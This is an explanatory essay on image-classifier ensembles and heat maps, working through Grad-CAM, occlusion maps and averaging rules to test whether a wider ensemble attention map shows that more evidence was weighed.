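# Whether an ensemble's wider attention map shows that it weighs more evidence

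## Image classifiers, ensembles and heat maps

An image classifier is a model that takes a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "husky" or "tennis ball". Researchers often publish the classifier's answer with a heat map, which gives each part of the image a score for its importance to the model's output. Many papers call this an attention map. An ensemble combines the outputs of several trained classifiers, called its members, into one prediction, usually by averaging. When an ensemble's heat map covers more of the image than a single model's, some authors take this as a sign that the ensemble weighs more evidence. Whether that inference holds depends on what the maps contain, which depends on how a classifier computes its answer.

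### From pixels to probabilities

Most of these maps come from convolutional networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer slides small filters (grids of learned numbers) across the output of the layer below. At every position, the filter multiplies the values beneath it by its numbers and adds up the products, so a filter that matches vertical edges produces large values where the image has them. The grid of values from one filter is called a channel. The network then sets negative values to zero, which is called ReLU (rectified linear unit). Many layers also shrink the grid by pooling, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

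*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical early convolutional network. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer has 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, which move two pixels at a time, and after pooling it produces 96 channels of 55 by 55 values. After four more layers, the output is 256 channels of 6 by 6 values. Later layers locate features less precisely but respond to more specific content. The second layer responded to corners and colour edges, the fourth to features such as dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards.

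The last stage turns this coarse grid into one number per class. Many networks average each channel over the whole grid, a step called global average pooling, and then take a weighted sum of the averages for each class. Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *CAPE*, write the stage as one equation. With $F_{ij}$ for the list of channel values at cell $(i,j)$ of a grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, and with learned weights $w_c$ and a learned constant $b_c$ for class $c$, it amounts to

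$$z_c = w_c \cdot \left(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\right) + b_c, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{z_{c'}}}.$$

$z_c$ is the logit, the model's raw score for the class, and can be any real number. The second formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits doesn't change them.

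A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes as another changes. If the gradient of the husky logit with respect to one pixel's brightness is 0.02, brightening that pixel by one unit raises the logit by about 0.02. A negative gradient would mean that brightening the pixel lowers the logit. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradient for every pixel in a single backward pass through the layers. These gradients hold only for small changes to that particular image. Because a convolutional network is far from linear, blacking out a pixel can change the logit by a very different amount from the gradient times the size of the change, and a pixel with a gradient near zero may still matter.

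### Why members differ, and how an ensemble averages them

Training begins with random weights and adjusts them example by example. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained every member of an ensemble on the same full dataset, varying only the starting weights and the order of the examples, and found this sufficient for good performance. They recommend five members as a default. Their results were worse when they used the older method of giving each member its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

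Training lowers a network's error step by step, and the error has many separate low regions, or basins. According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), the members of such an ensemble reliably end up in different ones. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) measured how much the resulting networks differ on the photograph collections CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the weights of two networks with different random starts were essentially orthogonal, meaning that the two long lists of numbers had almost nothing in common. The networks reached similar accuracy but disagreed about the labels of many individual images. Snapshots from a single training run agreed with each other far more. These differences in weights and answers don't show whether the members rely on different parts of the picture.

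An ensemble can average its members at two points. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues average the probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_c^{(m)},$$

where $M$ is the number of members and $p_c^{(m)}$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to class $c$. Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, average the logits instead and call the choice crucial to their results. Their ensembles can mix networks that take different kinds of input, such as sound and video. *HEDGE*, a detector of AI-generated images, also works with logits, though it gives its five members unequal weights. The reason that *HEDGE* (2026) offers is that the softmax squeezes large differences between logits into probabilities close to 0 or 1, which can hide how strongly the members disagree.

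Averaging the members' probabilities and averaging their logits can even pick different classes. Suppose three members choose between husky and malamute. One gives husky a logit 8 higher than malamute's, for a husky probability of 0.9997. The other two give malamute a lead of 2, so their husky probability is 0.119 each. Averaging the probabilities gives husky 0.41, so malamute wins. Averaging the logits gives husky a lead of (8 − 2 − 2)/3, or 1.33, which the softmax converts to a probability of 0.79, so husky wins. As *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) shows, averaging logits ranks the classes in the same order as a geometric average of the members' probabilities, so one extremely confident member can outweigh several mildly confident ones. A heat map for the ensemble may be computed from either combined output or from the members' separate maps.

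### Input gradients and maps made by hiding parts of the image

Methods for drawing heat maps fall into three families. The simplest displays the gradient at each pixel. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) approximate the network near a given image as a linear formula in which each pixel's weight is its gradient. A small change to a pixel with a large weight changes the class score a lot. For colour images, they use the largest absolute gradient among the three colours at each pixel. Because they use the absolute value, a pixel shows up equally strongly whether brightening it would raise or lower the class score.

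Simonyan and colleagues compute these gradients from the logit, before the softmax. They explain why when describing another technique in the same paper, which generates an artificial image that maximises a class's score: a fall in other classes' scores can raise a class's probability, but not its logit. They also warn that a map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, so they had to extend the marked region to areas of similar colour to outline the whole object.

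A second family of methods hides parts of the image and records how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and noted the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, that probability dropped sharply and the network's top label became "tennis ball", because the dog had a ball with it. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel of the fifth layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. The region that most strongly activates part of the network is therefore not always the region that most affects the answer.

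*Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) gives the procedure as an algorithm. The algorithm first records the probability $p$ for the intact image. For each mask, it hides the masked area, records the new probability $p'$, and adds $1 - p'/p$ to the heat map over that area. Finally, it divides the map by its total. If hiding a patch lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the algorithm adds 0.75 to the map over that patch; if the probability stays at 0.8, it adds nothing. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a variant called RISE, which hides many random combinations of patches instead of sliding a single one.

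These maps are easy to interpret because they record the effect of an actual change to the picture, but they take more computation than gradient maps. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) notes that covering a 224 by 224 image with separate patches of 8 by 8 pixels takes 784 runs of the network, while a gradient map takes one forward and one backward run. The choice of what to put in the gap is also a problem. Zhang and Günther (2026) point out in *FAME* that black squares add sharp edges, which a network may treat as features of some class, while blurring may leave enough information for the network to use.

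### Grad-CAM, with a worked example

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is the best-known member of the remaining family. It draws its map from the coarse grid inside the network. Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 studies in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* and found that Grad-CAM made up 36 of the 76 uses of an explanation method. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Grad-CAM*. They chose the last convolutional layer because it has class-specific content and still has some information about position. In a later version, they added that the maps became progressively worse at earlier layers.

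Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of channel $k$ at cell $(i,j)$, $y^c$ for the logit of class $c$, and $n$ for the number of cells in the grid. Each channel first receives a weight, the average over all cells of the logit's gradient with respect to that channel:

$$g_k^c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

A positive weight means that more activity in the channel tends to raise the class score. The map is then the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

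$$L^c_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k g_k^c A^k_{ij}\right).$$

A grid of 2 by 2 cells with two channels is small enough to work through by hand. Let the channels and the gradients of the husky logit be

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&3\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.4\\0.4&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^2}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.1&-0.4\\-0.2&-0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

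The gradients of channel 1 add up to 2.0, so its weight is 2.0/4 = 0.5. Those of channel 2 add up to −1.0, which gives a weight of −0.25. The top-left cell of the weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 0 = 2, and the other cells follow in the same way:

$$0.5\,A^1-0.25\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}\ \longrightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}\ \longrightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.25&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

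The first arrow removes the negative value. The second rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, here by dividing every cell by 2.

Each step discards information. Averaging the gradients leaves one number per channel, so the positions in the map come entirely from the channels' activity. The gradient of 0.8 in the top-left cell has no more effect there than anywhere else. Removing negative values leaves the top-right cell blank, although channel 2 is most active there and counts against husky. Selvaraju and colleagues remove these values deliberately, reasoning that such regions probably belong to other classes, but a blank cell can still strongly influence the answer. Rescaling removes the map's overall strength, so the final grid would be the same if every gradient were ten times larger. For this reason, Chowdhury and colleagues stress that the values rank regions only relative to the highest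 value in the same map.

In networks that end with global average pooling, the gradient of the logit with respect to a channel is the same at every cell. The weighted sum, before negative values are removed, then breaks the logit down cell by cell, apart from a constant factor and the constant $b_c$. If there are more layers between the grid and the logit, as in the older network VGG, the weights are a linear approximation to what those layers compute.

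The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, fills in the points between cells with a weighted average of their neighbours. Enlarging the example to 3 by 3, with the original cells at the corners, gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0\\0.625&0.4375&0.25\\0.25&0.375&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The centre is the mean of all four cells. The order of the steps also matters. Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, put enlargement before the removal of negatives in the formula for three-dimensional scans. In the example, the point midway along the top edge would then lie between 2 and −1 instead of between 2 and 0, and its rescaled value would be 0.25 instead of 0.5.

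A network with a 7 by 7 grid produces 49 numbers for an image of 50,176 pixels, and interpolating between them creates the smooth colouring. The map has no boundary until someone chooses a threshold. To draw boxes around objects, Selvaraju and colleagues kept the pixels above 15% of the map's maximum and boxed the largest connected region.

Enlargement also relies on the assumption that each cell depends only on the pixels directly beneath it. Zhang and Günther tested this by altering an image step by step to push one cell's activity towards zero, then recording which pixels had changed. In a photograph of a bear, some cells of the deep network ResNet101 depended on the head or an ear, while others depended on the whole body and the background. In deep face-recognition networks, cells in the top row depended on the middle of the face. Zhang and Günther show this on individual pictures and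 do not count how often it happens across a dataset, but the examples are enough to refute the assumption as a general rule. A red patch on the finished map therefore need not mean that the pixels under it produced the high value.

### Two meanings of "attention map"

The word "attention" has a loose and a strict use. Loosely, an attention map is any heat map of the regions that supposedly mattered. Chowdhury and colleagues use the term this way for class activation maps, the forerunners of Grad-CAM, and *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* describes saliency maps and heat maps in general as pictures of a model's attention. A plain convolutional network has no component called "attention", so the word here only describes the map.

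The stricter use comes from the transformer, a type of network that cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Each layer updates each patch's list with a weighted mixture of information from all the patches. These attention weights add up to one, and the network computes them anew for each image. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer research* describes how researchers display them as heat maps. A transformer has many layers, each with its own weights, so a picture of one layer covers only part of the computation. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) describes a method called rollout that combines the weights across layers.

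Attention weights and Grad-CAM values measure different things. An attention weight is one patch's share of a mixture, and later layers may amplify or cancel that contribution. Attention weights also do not depend on the class being explained, so a map of the raw weights is the same for "husky" as for "tennis ball", whereas Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each class. Some methods combine the two by multiplying attention weights by gradients. Reviewers of medical imaging treat them as separate categories. Al-Hammad and colleagues count nine uses of attention maps and 36 of Grad-CAM, and Bhati and colleagues accept an attention map as an explanation only if a study explicitly uses it to explain an output.

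The claim that an ensemble's wider attention map reflects more evidence is mostly about attention maps in the looser sense, meaning Grad-CAM and similar heat maps laid over the image.

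## The argument from a wider map to more evidence

### A study of childhood pneumonia

Research on childhood pneumonia gives a clear example of the inference. *Ensembles of Convolutional Neural Network models for pediatric pneumonia diagnosis* (Liz, Sánchez-Montañés and colleagues, 2021) used 950 chest X-rays of children. Its ensemble combined five networks with the same architecture (arrangement of layers), each trained on a different split of the data. Performance was measured by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a random X-ray showing the condition above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The average AUC rose from 0.80 for a single network to 0.89 for the ensemble, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 20% to 11%. The ensemble also outperformed networks adapted from CheXNet, an existing chest X-ray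 model, and did well on a second pneumonia dataset.

In the preprint of the study, *Ensembles of Convolutional Neural Networks for pediatric pneumonia diagnosis* (2020), the team made a heat map for each of the five networks and averaged them to produce the ensemble's map. They remark that the ensemble marks "a larger area" than one network does. They judged this by eye, without setting a threshold or measuring the share of the image above it.

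It is hard to tell which two maps they were comparing. The remark concerns an X-ray for which the ensemble's output was 26.7%, but the text points to a single-network map with an output of 98.7%. Another single-network map, under the same caption, has an output of 26.3% and is much more likely to be the one they meant. The 98.7% map seems to belong with a different ensemble map, which has an output of 96.6%. If the ensemble's map is also the wider one in that pair, the wider map had slightly lower confidence.

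A small drop in confidence doesn't refute the inference, because extra evidence can count against a diagnosis. But it doesn't support the inference either, because an average of probabilities can't exceed the highest of them. An ensemble that averages will therefore tend to be less confident than its most confident member, whatever parts of the X-ray the members use. In the 26.7% example, the map for the wrong class was also highlighted, so a large coloured area there was not a sign of evidence for the right answer.

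### Members that highlight different regions

In *Ensemble of CNN Classifiers Using Sugeno Fuzzy Integral Technique*, Kundu, Koilada and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion from the members' maps alone. They classified images of cervical cells with three networks. For one cell, ResNet-34's Grad-CAM map marked only the nucleus, DenseNet-161's marked the nucleus and the surrounding cytoplasm, and Inception v3's marked the nucleus and some outlying areas. They conclude that the ensemble's prediction gains "the complementary information provided by these different classifiers".

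*MENet* (Majumder, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument for lung CT scans. In its example of a malignant scan, one network's map marked the right part of the lung, another's the nodules, and the third's "the corners of the lung". According to the paper, this suggests that the networks capture "unique and complementary information". *Morphological classification of neurons based on Sugeno fuzzy integration and multi-classifier fusion* (He, Li and Song, 2024) compares maps for pictures of nerve cells. One network's map marked the left and right edges of a cell, another's the upper right and lower left, and the third's the middle. The paper argues that this shows "differences and complementarities between models" and makes combining them worthwhile.

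None of these three papers shows a heat map for the ensemble itself. The authors infer from differences between the members that the combination uses more information, and they point to its higher accuracy. Their results also include simple averaging, which makes a useful comparison:

| Study and test | Best member | Simple average | Authors' own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kundu and colleagues, Mendeley slides | 98.44% | 94.76% | 99.48% |
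| Kundu and colleagues, SIPaKMeD slides | 93.28% | 93.88% | 96.33% |
| Kundu and colleagues, SIPaKMeD single cells | 97.28% | 97.29% | 98.54% |
| Majumder and colleagues, lung CT | 99.45% | 98.82% | 99.54% |
| He and colleagues, 12 types of neuron | 96.73% | 97.28% | 97.82% |

Simple averaging did worse than the best member in two of the five tests and made almost no difference in a third. The members' maps don't depend on how their outputs are combined, so the maps cannot explain why one method gains and another loses. On the Mendeley slides, the best ensemble of Kundu and colleagues used only Inception v3 and DenseNet-161. It was 99.48% accurate with weights of 1 and 0.5 respectively, but swapping the weights reduced accuracy to 79.48%, although the networks and their maps were unchanged. The best ensemble for the SIPaKMeD slides also left out ResNet-34, even though its map was one of the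 three that supposedly complemented each other. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the weights using performance on the test images, which probably inflates their method's measured accuracy.

In the lung study, the ensemble made five errors on 1,097 images, and its best member made six. Those images include every benign scan in the dataset, so some were apparently used in training. The members with more relevant highlighted regions were also not more accurate. The network whose map marked the nodules was the least accurate of the three, at 97.26%, and the one whose map marked the corners of the lung was the most accurate.

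The same reasoning is common in newer work. *Multi-Attention Stacked Ensemble for Lung Cancer Detection in CT Scans* (2025) presents the members' maps as showing how the ensemble combines "complementary feature extraction strengths", and *Implementation of a Skin Lesion Detection System* (2025) presents them as proof that each member recognises "different lesion characteristics". In *SnapEnsemFS*, a study of bowel-tissue images, the members are snapshots from one training run. The researchers explain why the ensemble helps by pointing out that the members' maps partly overlap and partly differ, but almost any set of networks would produce such maps.

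*Exploring Synergistic Ensemble Learning* (2025) treats the idea as a hypothesis to check. If ensembles gain accuracy because their members are complementary, the ensembles with the largest gains should have members with visibly different maps. The paper concedes that Grad-CAM pictures "can be inconclusive" and adds a numerical comparison of the networks' internal features.

### Better coverage of a lesion

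Some papers that seem to make the same inference are making a different claim. *Robust and Explainable Framework to Address Data Scarcity in Diagnostic Imaging* (2024) comes closest to stating the inference. It says an ensemble can make more reliable predictions "by combining different models' attention and extending the coverage". Its ensemble, ETSEF, merges the internal features of several networks. The researchers had noticed that no single network's map covered the whole diseased area in their samples. In a brain scan with a meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain, every network gave the right label, but two of their maps highlighted areas outside the brain. ETSEF's map covered the tumour and left those areas out.

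The ensemble's map is better here because it matches the tumour more closely, partly by leaving out regions that the members' maps had marked. *EnsembleSkinNet* similarly reports that the ensemble's maps highlighted the correct part of a skin image in 96.5% of cases, compared with 92.3% for the best member. *Enhanced Macular Telangiectasia Type 2 Detection*, a study of an eye disease, says the ensemble's maps are better than the members' because they give "more focused results on the pathology of interest".

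So researchers have counted both wider and narrower maps in an ensemble's favour. In these cases, they value agreement with the region a doctor would examine. They can check this by comparing the map with an expert's outline of the lesion, but a good match doesn't show how many separate signs of disease the ensemble used.

### Five premises

To get from a wider map to the conclusion that an ensemble takes more evidence into account than a single model, the argument needs five premises:

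1. The picture maps the ensemble's own computation.
2. The extra width does not come from the way the researchers drew the picture.
3. The ensemble's prediction relies on the highlighted regions.
4. A larger highlighted area means more factors.
5. The ensemble weighs those factors together.

Any one of these can be false while the other four are true, and the papers already contain cases that put each in doubt.

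Many ensemble maps are built from the members' maps, as in the pneumonia study. *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) averages the Grad-CAM maps of nine members and presents the result as the regions that contributed most to the ensemble's prediction. *A Robust Ensemble of Convolutional Neural Networks for the Detection of Monkeypox* combines three members' maps by the same rule it uses to combine their predictions, and describes the result as "the areas on which the classifier has been focused". But each original map explains one member's score, and averaging the maps afterwards is not the same as explaining the combined score. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) is more careful, showing one member's map and labelling it as such "rather than ensemble-level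 explanations".

A map can become wider with no change in the model. *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal* (2025), a study of sound classification, combines two explanation methods, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, instead of several models. One of its combined maps takes the higher of the two values at each point, so it must be at least as wide as both originals at every threshold. The researchers measured the share of each map above thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 and found that this combined map had the largest share throughout. They interpret this as "a more comprehensive set of discriminative features", but the classifier and the evidence it used were the same for every map.

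An attention map does not establish that a prediction relies on the regions it highlights. Majumder and colleagues infer from the map that the corners of the lung supplied useful information. To confirm this, they would have to hide the corners and check whether the network's prediction changed. The corners might contain a real sign of disease, a scanner artifact that correlates with the diagnosis, or nothing that affects the output much.

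Even if the prediction relies on the whole highlighted area, the size of that area is a poor guide to how many factors the network uses. A cloudy patch that fills a third of a lung may count as a single sign of pneumonia, while the size, colour and outline of a cell's nucleus are three different signs in one small spot. A network that switched from using one large sign to using several signs in a small spot would use more factors but have a narrower map.

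Finally, an ensemble whose members use different factors may still not weigh them together. Kundu and colleagues describe a cell that Inception v3 and ResNet-34 both misclassified. DenseNet-161 classified it correctly and with much higher confidence, so the ensemble adopted its answer. A combined map of the three networks would suggest that the ensemble had balanced the factors they each used, even though DenseNet-161 had outweighed the other two.

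### What supports the argument

The argument draws on two well-supported ideas, that members can learn different cues and that ensembles are usually more accurate than their members. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, provide evidence for both. They adapted six existing networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated images, using 1,367 images with human ratings. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality were closely correlated (0.84), so a network could predict authenticity fairly well just by tracking quality.

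To find out which networks did so, Re Depaolini and Hasson calculated a partial correlation, which is the correlation left between predicted and actual authenticity after removing the part of each that quality predicts. It was 0.01 and 0.03 for the two VGG networks, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and ranged from 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four. The VGG networks had therefore learned to track quality, while the others had also learned something specific to authenticity. This evidence comes from the networks' predictions, so it doesn't depend on any heat map.

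The researchers then averaged the predictions of 60 models, ten versions of each of the six networks. The average had a correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings, compared with 0.64 for the best of the six. They also made heat maps by hiding patches of the image and recording how the ensemble's output changed. These maps do describe the ensemble's computation, but each image took several hours.

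These results support the pneumonia example only indirectly, because Re Depaolini and Hasson combined six different networks, whereas the five members in the study by Liz and colleagues share one architecture. When Re Depaolini and Hasson retrained the same network ten times, its Grad-CAM maps were similar each time, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. They retrained only the final layers, though, so networks trained in full could differ more.

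Higher accuracy also has a simpler possible explanation, which is that averaging cancels out some of the members' random errors. Suppose that $M$ members make numerical predictions whose errors average zero and have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the averaged prediction's error is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

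With five members and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the variance of the averaged error is $0.6\,\sigma^2$, 40% less than for a single member. All five networks could be using the same cloudy patch in an X-ray and misjudging its density in slightly different ways. Averaging would then make the estimate more accurate without using any other part of the image.

The conclusion could still be true even if the map is no evidence for it. A wider map is evidence only if it is more likely when the ensemble uses more of the image than when it doesn't. In terms of odds,

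$$\frac{P(\text{more}\mid\text{wider})}{P(\text{not more}\mid\text{wider})} = \frac{P(\text{more})}{P(\text{not more})}\times\frac{P(\text{wider}\mid\text{more})}{P(\text{wider}\mid\text{not more})}.$$

If averaging the members' maps produced a wider map 95% of the time in both cases, the last fraction would be 1 and a wider map would not change the odds. The five pneumonia networks may well have learned different signs of disease from their different training data, and their ensemble may use all of those signs. Researchers would have to measure the ensemble directly to find out.

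## How an ensemble's heat map is made and what sets its width

Grad-CAM builds its map from the channels of one network's last convolutional layer. An ensemble of five networks has five such layers. Channel 12 in one network does not correspond to channel 12 in another, and the layers may have different numbers of channels. Ordinary Grad-CAM therefore gives a separate map for each network. Researchers who want a single map for the ensemble have to choose how to make one, and their choice affects both what the map represents and how much of the image it colours.

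### Averaging the members' finished maps

The usual solution is to make a heat map for each member and then average the maps pixel by pixel, as Liz and colleagues did for their pneumonia networks. This is still current practice. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) sort pictures of blood cells into nine types by averaging the probabilities from three small networks. They then run Grad-CAM on each network separately and average the three heat maps "to represent the ensemble's attention regions". The averaged probabilities affect the final map only through the choice of class to explain.

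*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* shows a single member's map, which avoids combining maps. But that map explains the class that member predicts, so if the other members outvote it, the map explains a label the ensemble did not give.

An average of finished maps differs from a map of the ensemble because Grad-CAM removes negative values. Suppose an ensemble averages its members' logits. A natural way to extend Grad-CAM is to treat the channels of all $M$ members as one long list. A channel in one member has no effect on the other members, so the gradient of the averaged logit with respect to that channel is $1/M$ of the gradient of the member's own logit. Write $S_i^{(m)}$ for member $m$'s weighted sum of channels at pixel $i$, enlarged to the size of the image but with its negative values still in place. The weighted sum for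 the ensemble is then the average of the $S_i^{(m)}$, and the removal of negatives comes last. Averaging finished maps reverses these two steps, and the results obey

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\max\left(0,S_i^{(m)}\right)\ \ge\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}S_i^{(m)}\right).$$

The inequality holds because $\max(0,S)$ is never less than $S$ and never less than zero. If two members have values of 2 and −3 at a pixel, their average is −0.5, so the ensemble's own map is blank there. The members' finished maps have values of 2 and 0, which average to 1, so the averaged map highlights a pixel that, on balance, counts against the class.

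Averaging finished maps therefore never gives a lower value at any pixel than averaging before removing negatives. But it does not always give a wider map, because the last step usually rescales the map by its own maximum. Suppose two members have values of 10 and −6 at pixel A, and 1.5 each at pixel B. Averaging before removing negatives gives 2 at A and 1.5 at B, which rescale to 1 and 0.75. Averaging the finished maps gives 5 and 1.5, which rescale to 1 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, both pixels are highlighted in the ensemble's own map, but only A is highlighted in the average of finished maps.

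### Differentiating the ensemble's output

All members receive the same image, so researchers can also compute the gradient of the ensemble's output with respect to each pixel. For averaged logits, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

$$\bar z_c=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} z_c^{(m)}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{\partial \bar z_c}{\partial x_i}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\frac{\partial z_c^{(m)}}{\partial x_i},$$

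where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$. Gradients with opposite signs cancel. If brightening a pixel raises one member's logit at a rate of 0.03 and lowers those of two others at rates of 0.02 and 0.01, the ensemble's gradient is zero. If researchers instead drew each member's map from absolute gradients, as Simonyan and colleagues do, and averaged the three finished maps, the pixel would have a value of 0.02.

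The cancellation is easiest to interpret when the members are linear, meaning that each one multiplies every pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The gradient is then the list of weights, and it describes the effect of large changes as well as small ones. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, study small changes to an image that make several classifiers fail at once. They show that the gradient of a linear ensemble is the weighted sum of its members' weights, and they point out that this gradient hides information about individual members. For example, if two equally weighted linear members have weights of +1 and −1 on a pixel, both depend on it, but their ensemble doesn't. An average of the members' absolute maps would show that pixel as strongly as any other with weights of that size.

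Perdomo and Singer then compare gradient maps for five networks trained on ImageNet and for an ensemble that averages their logits. They smooth each map by averaging the gradients over slightly altered copies of the image. Judging by eye from one photograph, they find that the members' maps differ a good deal. The ensemble's map seems to contain something from each, but some regions central to individual members are less prominent in it. Cancellation could explain this, but so could dilution. If one member has a gradient of 0.05 at a pixel and the other four have gradients of zero, the ensemble's gradient is 0.01. Either way, a map of the ensemble's own output can lose regions that stand out in the members' maps.

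Many ensembles average probabilities instead, and this changes the gradient map. With two classes, a member's probability depends only on its lead $d_m$, the amount by which the logit of the class being explained exceeds the other logit. The chain rule gives

$$p_m=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d_m}},\qquad \frac{\partial \bar p}{\partial x_i}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}p_m(1-p_m)\,\frac{\partial d_m}{\partial x_i}.$$

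Each member's gradient now has a weight of $p_m(1-p_m)$. The weight is 0.24 for a member with a probability of 0.6 and about 0.001 for one with a probability of 0.999, so the uncertain member counts about 240 times as much. If four of five members are at 0.999, the fifth is at 0.6, and their leads have gradients of similar size, the fifth member has about 98% of the total weight, and the ensemble's map will look almost exactly like that member's.

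Converting the averaged probability back into a logit doesn't change the heat map, because the conversion multiplies the gradient by the same number at every pixel and rescaling removes that number. Mehmood and colleagues report that their ensemble's confidence was above 0.99 on most test images. In that range, small differences in the members' confidence have a large effect on these weights. A member with a confidence of 0.99 has a weight of 0.0099, about ten times the weight of a member at 0.999.

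### Hiding parts of the image from the whole ensemble

Methods that hide parts of the image need only the model's input and output, so it makes no difference that the members have separate layers. Researchers hide the same patch from every member, combine the new outputs by the ensemble's usual rule, and record how far the combined output falls. If the ensemble averages probabilities, and $p_m'$ is member $m$'s probability with the patch hidden, the fall is

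$$\bar p-\bar p'=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(p_m-p_m').$$

For this kind of map, averaging the members' maps gives the ensemble's own map, as long as researchers keep the negative values and don't rescale before averaging. If hiding a patch lowers one member's probability by 0.2 and raises another's by 0.2, the average probability does not change, so the ensemble's map shows zero there. Setting the negative value to zero before averaging would give 0.1 instead.

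Some methods record the relative fall in probability, $1-p'/p$. The ensemble's relative fall is an average of its members' relative falls, with each member weighted in proportion to its original probability. For two members at 0.999 and 0.6, the weights are 62% and 38%. In the gradient of the averaged probability, they are 0.4% and 99.6%. Both maps describe the ensemble's own computation, but they can highlight different regions. A very confident member hardly responds to a small change in brightness, yet it may respond strongly when a whole region disappears. A member at 0.999 has a lead of 6.9, so hiding a region that reduces the lead by 8 would lower its probability to 0.25.

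This approach maps the ensemble's own computation, but it is slow. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (Mahlau and Nolde, 2022) used 5,000 random masks per image for RISE, which hides many patches at a time. An ensemble of five networks would need 25,000 runs for the same map. Averaged Grad-CAM maps need only one forward and one backward pass per member, which probably explains much of their popularity.

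### How the combination rule and threshold set the width

The width of a heat map is the share of the image where its value exceeds a stated threshold. Two simple cases, each with three members and a threshold of 0.5, show how much the width depends on how researchers combine the members' maps.

In the first case, each member's map has a value of 1 over a different tenth of the image and 0 elsewhere, so its width is 10%. The averaged map has a value of 1/3 over 30% of the image, so nothing reaches the threshold and the width is 0%. Rescaling raises the highest value from 1/3 to 1, and the width becomes 30%. Rescaling doesn't change the networks, their predictions or the averaged map's pattern, but it takes the ensemble's map from narrower than any member's to three times as wide.

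In the other case, all three members mark the same 5% of the image, and each marks another 5% that the others leave blank. Each member's width is again 10%. The averaged map has a value of 1 in the shared region and 1/3 in the regions that only one member marks. Its highest value is already 1, so rescaling changes nothing. Only the shared region is above the threshold, so the ensemble's map has a width of 5%, half that of any member, even though the members together mark 20% of the image.

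Other rules give other widths. The median keeps what most members mark, the minimum keeps only what all of them mark, and the maximum keeps everything that any of them marks:

| How the map is made | Separate regions | Shared and private regions |
|---|---|---|
| One member, threshold 0.5 | 10% | 10% |
| Average without rescaling, threshold 0.5 | 0% | 5% |
| Average with rescaling, threshold 0.5 | 30% | 5% |
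| Average with rescaling, threshold 0.3 | 30% | 20% |
| Median, threshold 0.5 | 0% | 5% |
| Minimum, threshold 0.5 | 0% | 5% |
| Maximum, threshold 0.5 | 30% | 20% |

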